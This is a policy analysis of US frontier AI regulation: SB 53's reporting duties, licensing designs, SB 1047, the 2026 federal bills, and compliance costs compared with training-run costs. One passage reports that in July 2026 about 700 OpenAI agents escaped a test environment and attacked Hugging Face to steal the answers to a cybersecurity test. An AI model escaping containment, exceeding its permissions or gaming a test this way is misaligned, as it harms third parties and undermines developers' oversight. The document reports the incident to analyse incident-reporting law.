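Much of the reasoning behind SB 53 comes from the California Report, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to address serious risks without giving up the technology's benefits, and called their approach "trust but verify". Developers know far more about their models than the state does, so the state should let them design their own safety measures but require evidence that the measures work.

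*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, explains why regulation might begin with reporting. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in a bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. A reporting duty lets a government act early and gather the evidence it would need to justify a stricter rule, while spending little if the danger turns out to be small.

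The duties are proportionate to the developer's resources and the likely danger. Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to decide what a policy was for before choosing its threshold. They were wary of thresholds based only on company size, since a small company can build a risky model and a large one may build nothing of concern. They thought compute was the best available measure of cost, but that it usually worked better when combined with other measures. SB 53 combines two, using compute to determine which developers are covered and revenue to determine how extensive their duties are.

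This argument depends on the state checking the evidence. The California Report warned that transparency was not enough, because tobacco companies had misled the public about existing evidence, and it called for independent verification. SB 53 mostly leaves that out. It requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but not to use any. So SB 53 costs little partly because California has only half carried out the report's plan. An outside check such as the Illinois audit is closer to what the report called for, and it will cost more.

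### Regulating the company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further than SB 53 in basing the rules on the company. They argue that compute is a weak measure of danger, and that important risks depend on how the whole company works rather than on the properties of any one model. Examples are how well a developer guards its weights, supervises its staff and handles unreleased models. A rule that applies only when a particular model crosses a threshold could miss much of this.

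SB 53 mixes the two approaches. The law applies to a developer based on the compute used to train a model, and the transparency report is about that model, but the framework covers the whole company, including how it uses its models internally.

Their suggested threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development would also cover different firms from SB 53. A start-up might have raised several billion dollars from investors and spend $1.5 billion a year on research, but have revenue of only $100 million. Their threshold would cover it in full, while SB 53 would treat it as a small developer. An older software company with revenue of $600 million that spends $200 million on AI and trains one model just above 10^26 FLOP would be a large developer under SB 53 but exempt under their threshold.

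Spending is probably the better guide to which companies are working at the frontier. A spending threshold also protects small newcomers better, since no company can reach it without a great deal of money. But it would cover a well-funded challenger sooner, and that may be the company most likely to threaten the established ones.

Company-level duties also have a drawback for small firms that cross the threshold, because they make compliance more of a fixed cost. If a framework takes ten people to maintain, a company with ten models needs one person per model, while a company with a single model needs ten. Under a duty that applied to each model separately, the work would grow with the number of models. The threshold for company-level duties therefore has to be high enough to exempt firms that would struggle with the fixed cost, and at $1 billion in annual spending it almost certainly is.

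### The complaint that reporting protects too little

Some supporters of regulation think SB 53 is cheap because it does so little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls it a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. The group says SB 53 lacks a way to check that companies keep their promises, a minimum standard for those promises, a way to update the law quickly, and any power to respond to an emergency.

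The lack of a minimum standard is the most serious of these. Under SB 53, a company could publish a framework saying that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. The company must follow its framework, but it can drop a promise it regrets if it publishes the change within 30 days. The law also has no separate requirement for a company to reduce the danger if it discovers that a model already on the market is dangerous. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project founder who brought the complaint against OpenAI, described the law's requirement in similar terms: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

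This criticism weakens the objection that reporting duties keep out new companies. If the law accepts any honest framework, a newcomer can write a short one and promise only what it can afford. But that freedom also weakens the case that the law makes anyone safer. Public embarrassment may discourage a well-known developer from promising nothing, but a little-known company has less reputation to lose.

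An attack in July 2026 tested the incident-reporting duty in SB 53. AI agents at OpenAI, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack and that they were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they had been given. At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

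The Institute for Law & AI thinks the legal answer is less certain. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, and three of the four categories require actual harm. The hack could only fall under the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer. One side could argue that the agents were evading OpenAI's controls, and that the exception for tests designed to provoke deception did not apply because this was a test of hacking. The other could answer that breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception, or that this attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A duty meant to warn the state of danger is not working well if lawyers can disagree about whether it covers hundreds of AI agents attacking another company.

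*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (LAist, 2026). The case shows that a developer can be sued even when it owes no incident report, although a lawsuit comes after the damage.

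Defenders of the present laws mostly accept that they are a beginning. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues write that California should go beyond SB 53, and that it will need better ways to evaluate models and fuller information on serious incidents. These defenders' closeness to the policy gives their views some weight, but they are not disinterested. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California Report and co-wrote the Carnegie study, has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI.

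The Carnegie study also lists choices California still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. These choices will affect the cost of compliance and the value of the information. Under the same legal wording, a new company could comply quickly if a ten-page framework is enough, but would need specialist staff if officials expect hundreds of pages of test results.

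California may soon go much further. In November 2026, a group of state officials and outside experts recommended minimum standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and release, wider incident reporting, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals would fill most of the gaps that Americans for Responsible Innovation identified.

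These measures would differ in cost. A wider definition of an incident costs little for a developer that has none to report, and would have covered the Hugging Face attack if the legislature had written it to include serious cyberattacks that injure nobody. Until the state uses it, a shutdown power costs a developer little beyond the work of making sure a shutdown is possible. Independent testing at every stage would cost every covered company money whether or not anything went wrong, and if a developer had to pass the tests before it could continue, it would in effect need a licence.

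## The case for licences with duties that grow with compute

Supporters of licensing think closing the gaps in SB 53 would not be enough, because a report gives officials information but no power to stop a release. They want the state to judge a model before the public can use it, and some want it to judge the developer's plans before training starts. On competition, they answer that only companies rich enough to train frontier models would have to pay the costs of licensing.

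### Why a report may not be enough

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a detailed design for a frontier licence. It opens with a case from 1937, when the American company S.E. Massengill brought out a liquid form of a drug for strep throat. The company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether it was toxic. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before inspectors had retrieved the last of it. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

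A reporting duty would have done less than a licensing requirement. If Massengill had had to publish its tests, an alert doctor might have noticed that none of them measured toxicity. But doctors were reporting deaths within about a month, which left little time to notice, and even officials who had read the report in time would have had no power to keep the drug off the market.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other campaign groups made a similar complaint about AI in a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026. They wrote that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, which the government, rather than the companies, should set. They also wanted mandatory, independent audits. None of these measures strictly needs a licence. American carmakers, for example, must meet federal safety standards, but they certify their own cars, and the government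 steps in later if something is wrong.

A licence adds a check before any harm occurs, which is most valuable when the harm is hard to undo. Officials cannot recall a model once outsiders have copied its weights, the way they can recall a car with bad brakes after the first few accidents.

This reasoning goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), in which Anderljung and colleagues worried that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that capable models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards and reporting duties, and considered licences as one way to enforce the standards. In *The Case for Pre-emptive Authorizations for AI Training*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, argued for requiring approval before training begins. A check at release comes too late if someone has already stolen the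 model or if it does damage during testing. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 started in a test environment, so a licence that governed only release might not have prevented it.

### From application to withdrawal

Salvador bases the design on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft. A new agency, perhaps inside the Department of Energy, would run the process. Any company planning to train a model above a large compute threshold would have to apply.

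Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company wants to train a model using ten times that much compute. It first applies for a training authorisation. In the application, the company describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will grow during training, and shows that it has put agreed safety and security measures in place. No model exists yet, so the agency can judge only the plans and precautions. The company may not start training until the agency agrees.

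While the agency monitors the training, it writes a "certification basis", a list of specific requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. For example, the agency might require that the model give novices no real help in making a known pathogen, and the company might test this by comparing how far novices get with and without the model. Salvador also suggests estimating the model's abilities at intervals during training to check whether they are growing faster than the company forecast.

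After training, the company runs the experiments and the agency checks the results against the list. If the model passes, the agency issues a deployment card that states the conditions of release, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards. For example, the card might let the company offer the model through its own website but not publish the weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that if a model fails, a regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

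The agency's power would continue after release, because a model may behave in new ways once many more people use it. Salvador wants the agency to be able to order a recall, much as the FAA grounded one type of Boeing 737 in 2024 until the aircraft were inspected. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can collect every copy once the weights are published. The agency would have to get its first decision on such a model right, so it would probably be stricter. A recall would also hurt a newcomer with a single model more than an established company that could move its customers to another one.

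Salvador expects the process to fit easily into developers' work, since they already plan, train, test and release models in roughly this order. The sequence does match, but the pauses for official decisions would be new and may burden developers more than the paperwork. The government could start by requiring approval before release and add approval before training later, when models become more tempting to steal.

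### Why a compute threshold might protect newcomers

Belfield calls this approach "compute-indexed" regulation, under which models that take more computing to train receive more scrutiny. Developers would at first only notify the government of a large training run. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear operators write. Eventually they might need a regulator's approval for the run, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A company that refused to take part could lose the right to amass the chips it needed.

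Belfield thinks such licences would do little harm to small companies. The companies that can afford a frontier training run can probably also afford the scrutiny, so "compliance costs would be a small fraction of the overall cost of development". By 2030 the largest run could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, in a data centre that draws as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce. No start-up, university or open-source project could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars this would take, so requiring a licence for such a run would not exclude anyone who could otherwise have attempted it.

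This is a reasonable inference about start-ups, but Belfield does not estimate the cost of compliance. It is also less reassuring for the companies just behind the leaders. Whether they stay in the market depends on how that cost compares with their expected profit, which may be much smaller than their budget. In the earlier example of two subscription companies, the $60 million rule added less than 5% to the smaller company's total costs and still drove it out of the market.

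The threshold would also have to rise. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 2,000 times the size of one at 10^26, so a licence that still applied at 10^26 would cover many models far behind the frontier. Belfield assumes that governments will raise the threshold over time, but they may fall behind if each increase requires a new statute.

Belfield presents notice, safety case and approval as stages a government might reach over several years, but they could also work as tiers in a single law. Developers might have to give notice above 10^26 FLOP, submit a safety case above 10^27, and get approval only above 10^28. A newcomer would then only have to give notice of its first large model, while the leaders waited for approval to train theirs. Such a law could help smaller rivals catch up, although they would face the same wait when they reached the top tier.

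### SB 1047 as a scaled law without a licence

California's SB 1047 shows how legislators could tie duties to scale without creating a licence. It covered a model only if the training run used more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million.

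Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

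SB 1047 fell short of a licence because it would not have required any official's approval. It would still have gone further than SB 53 by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged that risk first, and the attorney general could have challenged the judgement in court.

The maximum fine for a violation that caused death, injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety rose with the cost of the computing used to train the model. It was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For a $1 billion training run, the limits were $100 million and $300 million, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation for a run of any size. The costs of the protocol and the audit would still have been largely fixed.

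The $100 million floor dealt with Ball's worry about fixed thresholds. Once cheaper computing brought the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run below $100 million, the law would no longer have covered it.

In his veto message, Governor Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He objected that the bill would leave out some small developers, whereas critics who fear entrenchment usually complain that a rule will reach them.

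### The federal bills of 2026

Congress has moved closer to licensing since then. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group of representatives introduced in July. The bill combined reporting with independent audits, and its duties varied with developer size. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, it also gave the government an emergency power and overrode state laws in three areas. Its first tier began at 10^26 FLOP, and a higher tier covered developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. The $1 billion figure matches the threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

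By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were before Congress by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

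| Bill | Kind of rule | Who tests the models | How the government can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Reporting and audits, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | By blocking a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Binding safety standards, with tests before internal or public use | Government evaluators inside the company | By order of the Commerce Secretary |
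| MONITOR Act | Licence | Independent verification organisations | By withholding approval |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest case of a licence, because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and wrote that the law should require them of all companies. The bill's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes its target more narrowly as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". For a company just behind the leaders, exactly where the bill's coverage falls between those two descriptions could matter more than anything else in it.

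The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties for frontier laboratories, and an emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. These provisions alone would make it a strict reporting law. But models would also have to meet government standards, and officials would test them before anyone used them, even inside the company. If a developer had to wait for officials to finish testing, the Act would in effect require a licence. If the developer could proceed unless the Commerce Secretary objected, the rule would resemble American chemicals law before 2016.

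The draft contains another power that could affect competition more than either. Hashim and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities or the resources behind them grow. If every company could at most double its training compute each year, a challenger with half the leader's compute could never catch up unless the leader slowed down. A limit that applied only to the most advanced models would instead give challengers time to close the gap. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force, but the emergency power would apply almost at once.

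The federal government may already require something like a licence. The executive order of June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing, but in October Conner (2026) argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that a later White House framework amounts to it in practice. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or which companies had seen it. That could put newcomers at a greater disadvantage than a licence with published requirements, because a company in regular contact with the White House would know what officials expected, while a new one would have to guess. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the current practice into law, which would at least make the requirements public.

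### Whether an agency could judge the models

Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise to decide whether a model is safe. Salvador concedes much of this, acknowledging that nobody yet has a complete list of the conditions a model must meet before release or reliable experiments for testing them, and that a company might falsify its results. *Certified Safe* therefore asks governments and researchers to start improving the tests and defining the release conditions well before a licence exists.

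Salvador's other answer is that the agency would have few models to examine. Belfield counts five to ten companies that each train a frontier model once or twice a year, which would mean five to twenty applications a year. A specialist agency could examine each one closely. But the number would rise quickly if every substantial update needed a new approval.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the agency's staffing. Without a deadline, developers would have to wait whenever the agency fell behind. Drug regulation involved a similar trade-off. The 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug,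 and in 1962 Congress extended this to 180 days.

A short-staffed agency may also rely on the companies it is meant to check. Salvador cites the FAA's excellent record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes the two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the design after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's employees. An AI agency would be under even more pressure to do the same, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers.

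Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, called licensing impractical and anti-competitive in a 2023 essay for the Brookings Institution. He would keep the obligations that usually come with a licence, such as a duty of care, but drop the licence itself, an approach close to that of SB 1047. Supporters of licensing would reply that such duties often take effect only when someone sues, after the model is already in use. A licence also doesn't have to limit the number of competitors. In Salvador's design the agency approves every model that meets the requirements, unlike the old airline board that admitted no new trunk carriers. Licensing could still shut companies out through cost, delay or biased decisions. Salvador accepts that the process could be too burdensome for small or new firms, and repeats a suggestion from Anderljung and colleagues that the government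 subsidise those firms' compliance.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic problem in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). They argue that as capable models become cheaper to build, more people can make them, so licensing will not keep such models from malicious users for long. It would also concentrate the industry in a few companies. They would rather strengthen the defences of likely targets, for example by making software harder to hack.

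Salvador gives an example of how fast this can happen. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion weights. By late 2023 Mistral-7B, with only 7 billion, beat it on a widely used multiple-choice test. If dangerous abilities follow the same course, a compute threshold cannot spare small companies from applying for licences without also missing their dangerous models. Belfield admits that the case for compute-based rules would be much weaker if algorithms improved enough to make huge training runs unnecessary.

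A licence could still give hospitals, banks and software companies time to prepare for a dangerous ability. The largest developers will probably be the first to build a model with that ability, and cheaper versions will follow. A delay of two years would be useful, but if cheaper versions arrive within a few months, the leading developers will have borne the cost of a licence for little extra safety.

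## What compliance costs compared with a training run

The argument for reporting duties depends on how much a developer spends on compliance relative to what it spends on making a model. Most compliance figures are educated guesses, and the cost of making a model can mean either the computing for the final training run or everything the company spent on the way to it, which may be four to ten times as much.

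### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for frontier AI developers in the Federal Register (2024). President Biden's executive order on AI had told the department to collect information from companies building powerful models. The rule would have covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or acquired a cluster of linked machines that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

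Every quarter, a covered company would have emailed the department a notice of the work it planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions about the company's training runs, its security, who held the model's weights, and how the model had done in safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. It would not have needed anyone's approval at any stage, but if it stopped this kind of work, it would have had to confirm that for seven more quarters.

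The department estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15, each would have spent about 333 hours, or about two months of one person's time. If there were five, each would have spent 1,000 hours. The department didn't break down the total or convert it into dollars. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final, and the rule never took effect.

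*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, discusses the proposal alongside California's new privacy rules. Economists who assessed those rules for the state used an average wage of $56.40 an hour for a mix of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. At that rate, 333 hours cost about $18,800. Contractors would cost more. At the article's highest rate, $395 an hour for a contract software engineer, the same hours would cost about $132,000.

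### Whether 5,000 hours was too low

The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the department that 5,000 hours was a significant underestimate. These groups have an interest in a high figure, but they may well have been right, because four rounds of questions a year about a model still in training could easily take one person more than two months.

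The only dollar figure in the dispute comes from Peko Wan, who told the trade publication PYMNTS that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Wan runs Pundi X, which helps shops accept payments in cryptocurrency, and has no evident experience of training frontier models. Rinehart repeats the estimate without showing how it was calculated. At $395 an hour, it implies between 1,400 and 2,100 hours of work a year. That isn't absurd for a company with several large models, but the estimate is weak evidence.

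Rinehart also asked three language models to play a compliance officer at a company under the rule. ChatGPT's estimate for the first year was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. Rinehart concludes that the models consistently predicted higher costs than the official sources, but for this rule ChatGPT's estimate was below the official 333 hours. The spread mainly suggests that neither the models nor the human estimators had much information to work from, so Rinehart's description of the exercise as a "gut check" seems about right.

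There is also little reason to assume that official estimates always err in the same direction. According to Rinehart, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork in 2018. One was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

If the largest of the three guesses is correct and the company pays the contract engineer's rate for every hour, the rule would cost it 1,140 × $395 = $450,300 in the first year. This figure is deliberately high for a duty that consists of sending notices and answering questions.

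Rinehart warns that AI rules could cost the economy billions of dollars, a total that large because it counts many businesses. California's economists estimated that a privacy risk assessment would cost one business $6,768 in its first year (120 hours at $56.40). If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do one, the total would be $354 million. If only 15 did, it would be about $100,000. A total for the whole economy is therefore a poor measure of the burden on a frontier developer, or on a newcomer that wants to become one.

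### The Future Society's estimate for a stricter European rule

Sending notices is cheap, but testing a model and documenting the results might not be. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is the most detailed attempt to estimate what that work costs. The non-profit published it while the EU was negotiating the final text of its AI law. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version of the rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation. The article would have required developers to assess and reduce risks, involve independent experts, write extensive technical documentation, and run a quality management system (a set of procedures for ensuring that all this is done properly). The EU never adopted the article in that form.

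The estimate has three parts, which change with the size of the model as follows.

| | Model of 10^24 FLOP | Model of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million |
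| Cost share | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The Future Society assumed that a developer would add five people for three months to carry out internal evaluation. Three would be operations and legal staff earning €200,000 a year each, and two would be safety researchers earning €424,906 each, the highest salary The Future Society could find in a job advertisement. Their pay for the three months comes to about €362,500. Each tenfold increase in training compute lengthens the work by a third, so the same team would need a little over five months for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

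An external evaluation of the smaller model lasts a month and costs about €92,000. That covers ten days of an outside expert's time at $3,000 a day, a flat fee of €30,000, and some help from the developer's own staff. The analysis also allows for a 10% chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation, so the figure in the table is roughly 1.1 × €92,000. For the larger model, the evaluation lasts three months and the chance of failing the first time is 90%.

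The cost of documentation and quality management comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which put the documents at €20,000 to €30,000 and the quality management system at about €330,000. It is the same for both models. (The 1.34% is a share of the investment and the compliance cost together. Dividing by the investment alone gives 1.36%.)

Several of these assumptions raise the estimate. San Francisco salaries are two to three times those in Europe, and the five people are in addition to any safety testers the company already has. The Future Society wanted stricter rules than those under negotiation and used its results to argue for them, so it had a reason to present the costs as small. It seems to have tried to avoid understating them by choosing high salaries and the strictest draft.

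Other assumptions lower the estimate, and the most important concerns models that fail their evaluation. The analysis puts the chance that a 10^26 FLOP model fails at 90%, and it includes the cost of a second evaluation. But it leaves out the cost of fixing the model in between, as well as sales lost during the delay, which could be the largest cost of a rule that makes developers wait. It counts only the evaluations, the documents and the quality management system, so it also excludes some of the article's other requirements, such as checking the suitability of training data.

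The larger problem is that The Future Society compared compliance with the whole investment needed to build a model, including the full purchase price of the chips, rather than with the cost of a training run. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, it counted 25,000 chips at $12,500 each, or $312.5 million, plus other hardware, a year of staff costs and electricity, for a total of about €457 million. It argued that money for chips was the real bottleneck and that leading developers often had to buy their own because cloud companies could not rent them enough at once. The total is a fair measure of what it takes to enter the industry from nothing. But a company can use the same chips to train its next model or serve customers, so charging their full price to one model makes the compliance cost look smaller than it is.

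The staff costs also look high for a small model. The analysis assumes €41.4 million of labour for a model of any size, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. For a 10^24 FLOP model, that is 68% of the total investment. If a start-up spent €5 million on staff and as much on hardware and electricity as the analysis assumes, it would invest €24.3 million, and compliance costs would rise from 1.34% to about 3.4% of the investment.

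### What a training run costs in 2026

A training run of fixed size gets cheaper as chips improve, while the largest runs get more expensive because developers keep making them larger. A newcomer that has just reached the legal threshold pays for a run of fixed size, and the leading developers pay for the largest runs.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at about $70 million in mid-2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, uses a formula based on the price of renting chips. The formula divides the number of operations in the run by the number one chip can usefully perform in an hour, then multiplies the result by the hourly rent per chip.

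An Nvidia H800, the chip Denain and Wu assume for two Chinese developers, can in theory perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. If it reaches a quarter of its theoretical speed, it performs 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600 = 8.9 × 10^17 useful operations an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs $225 million at $2 an hour. Within the ranges they use for most training (15% to 35% of full speed, and $1.50 to $3 an hour), the cost runs from $120 million to $560 million.

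American developers probably pay less, because they can use better chips and often own them. A round $100 million for a run at the threshold is between the $70 million estimate and the rental figures, and it matches the minimum cost that legislators chose for SB 1047.

The largest runs cost several times as much. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final run has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a single run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski put the 2026 figure in the hundreds of millions of dollars, relying partly on a consultancy. Dror Poleg's dashboard, which uses Epoch AI's data, is consistent with this, showing a roughly tenfold increase between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. These estimates are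 much lower than the price of the hardware because they count chip costs only for the part of the chips' working life that a run uses. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion to build, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

At these rental prices, a 10^26 FLOP training run costs $225 million. The European compliance package for that model costs $1.53 million at the exchange rate in the 2023 analysis, about $1.08 to the euro. That is 0.7% of the cost of the run, ten times the share that The Future Society reported. For a 10^24 FLOP model, the package costs about $890,000 and the run only $2.25 million, so the share is 40%.

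Changing the denominator can raise the relative cost of compliance from 1.34% to 40%. The higher figure overstates the burden relative to the full cost of making a model, because its denominator leaves out staff and experiments. But it shows why the compute threshold matters so much to the argument that reporting is cheap. A duty that is trivial at 10^26 FLOP could be a serious expense at 10^24, where American frontier laws do not apply.

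### One run or the whole development budget

Before the final training run, a developer tries out ideas on small models, generates training data, and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of the models it released. Two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed similar information when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Over periods of about a year, final runs accounted for 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. These percentages are uncertain. For example, MiniMax's share would be close to 12% without its video models.

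The table below compares five possible compliance costs with two sizes of training run and OpenAI's 2024 spending. The last compliance cost is the pay of ten full-time staff, five in operations and legal roles and five safety researchers, at the 2023 salaries above. It comes to about €3.1 million, or $3.4 million.

| Compliance cost | Run at the threshold ($100 million) | Frontier run ($500 million) | OpenAI's research computing in 2024 ($5 billion) |
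|---|---|---|---|
| 333 hours at $56.40 ($18,800) | 0.02% | 0.004% | 0.0004% |
| 1,140 hours at $395 ($450,300) | 0.5% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| Wan's higher figure ($815,500) | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Evaluations and documents under the EU draft ($1.53 million) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Ten full-time staff ($3.4 million) | 3.4% | 0.7% | 0.07% |

The first two rows are the closest to a pure reporting duty. Even at the high estimate of $450,300, such a duty costs about 0.5% of a single training run at the threshold. Defenders of reporting are right that this is "almost nothing", and they would still be right if the true cost were twice the estimate. Their claim is weaker for a permanent team of ten, which could cost 3.4% of a $100 million run.

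The shares in the right-hand column are out of date and must now be much smaller. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows OpenAI's compute spending growing threefold a year. If its spending on research computing grew at the same rate, it would reach about $45 billion in 2026, and each share would be a ninth of the one in the table.

Compliance would also cost little compared with Anthropic's spending, although the company's accounts don't separate research from serving customers. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's losses and revenue projections for 2025 implied total spending of about $9.7 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), computing and infrastructure cost almost as much in the first half of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that they cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion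 a year. If only a quarter of that annual amount went on research and training, a $3.4 million compliance team would cost about 0.03% of what Anthropic spends on that work.

The right denominator depends partly on what the law requires. A transparency report concerns one model, so it makes sense to compare its cost with the cost of that model. A safety framework covers the whole company for a year, so it makes sense to compare its cost with a year's development budget. Comparing a year of staff costs with one training run overstates the burden if the company trains several models a year, while comparing the cost of evaluating one model with the price of a data centre understates it.

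The comparison also depends on the company. If most of a leader's spending goes on finding out what works, as Denain and Wu suggest, a competitor that learns from the leader may be able to match its model for a fraction of the cost. The same compliance cost would then take a larger share of the competitor's much smaller development budget. MiniMax's ratio fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

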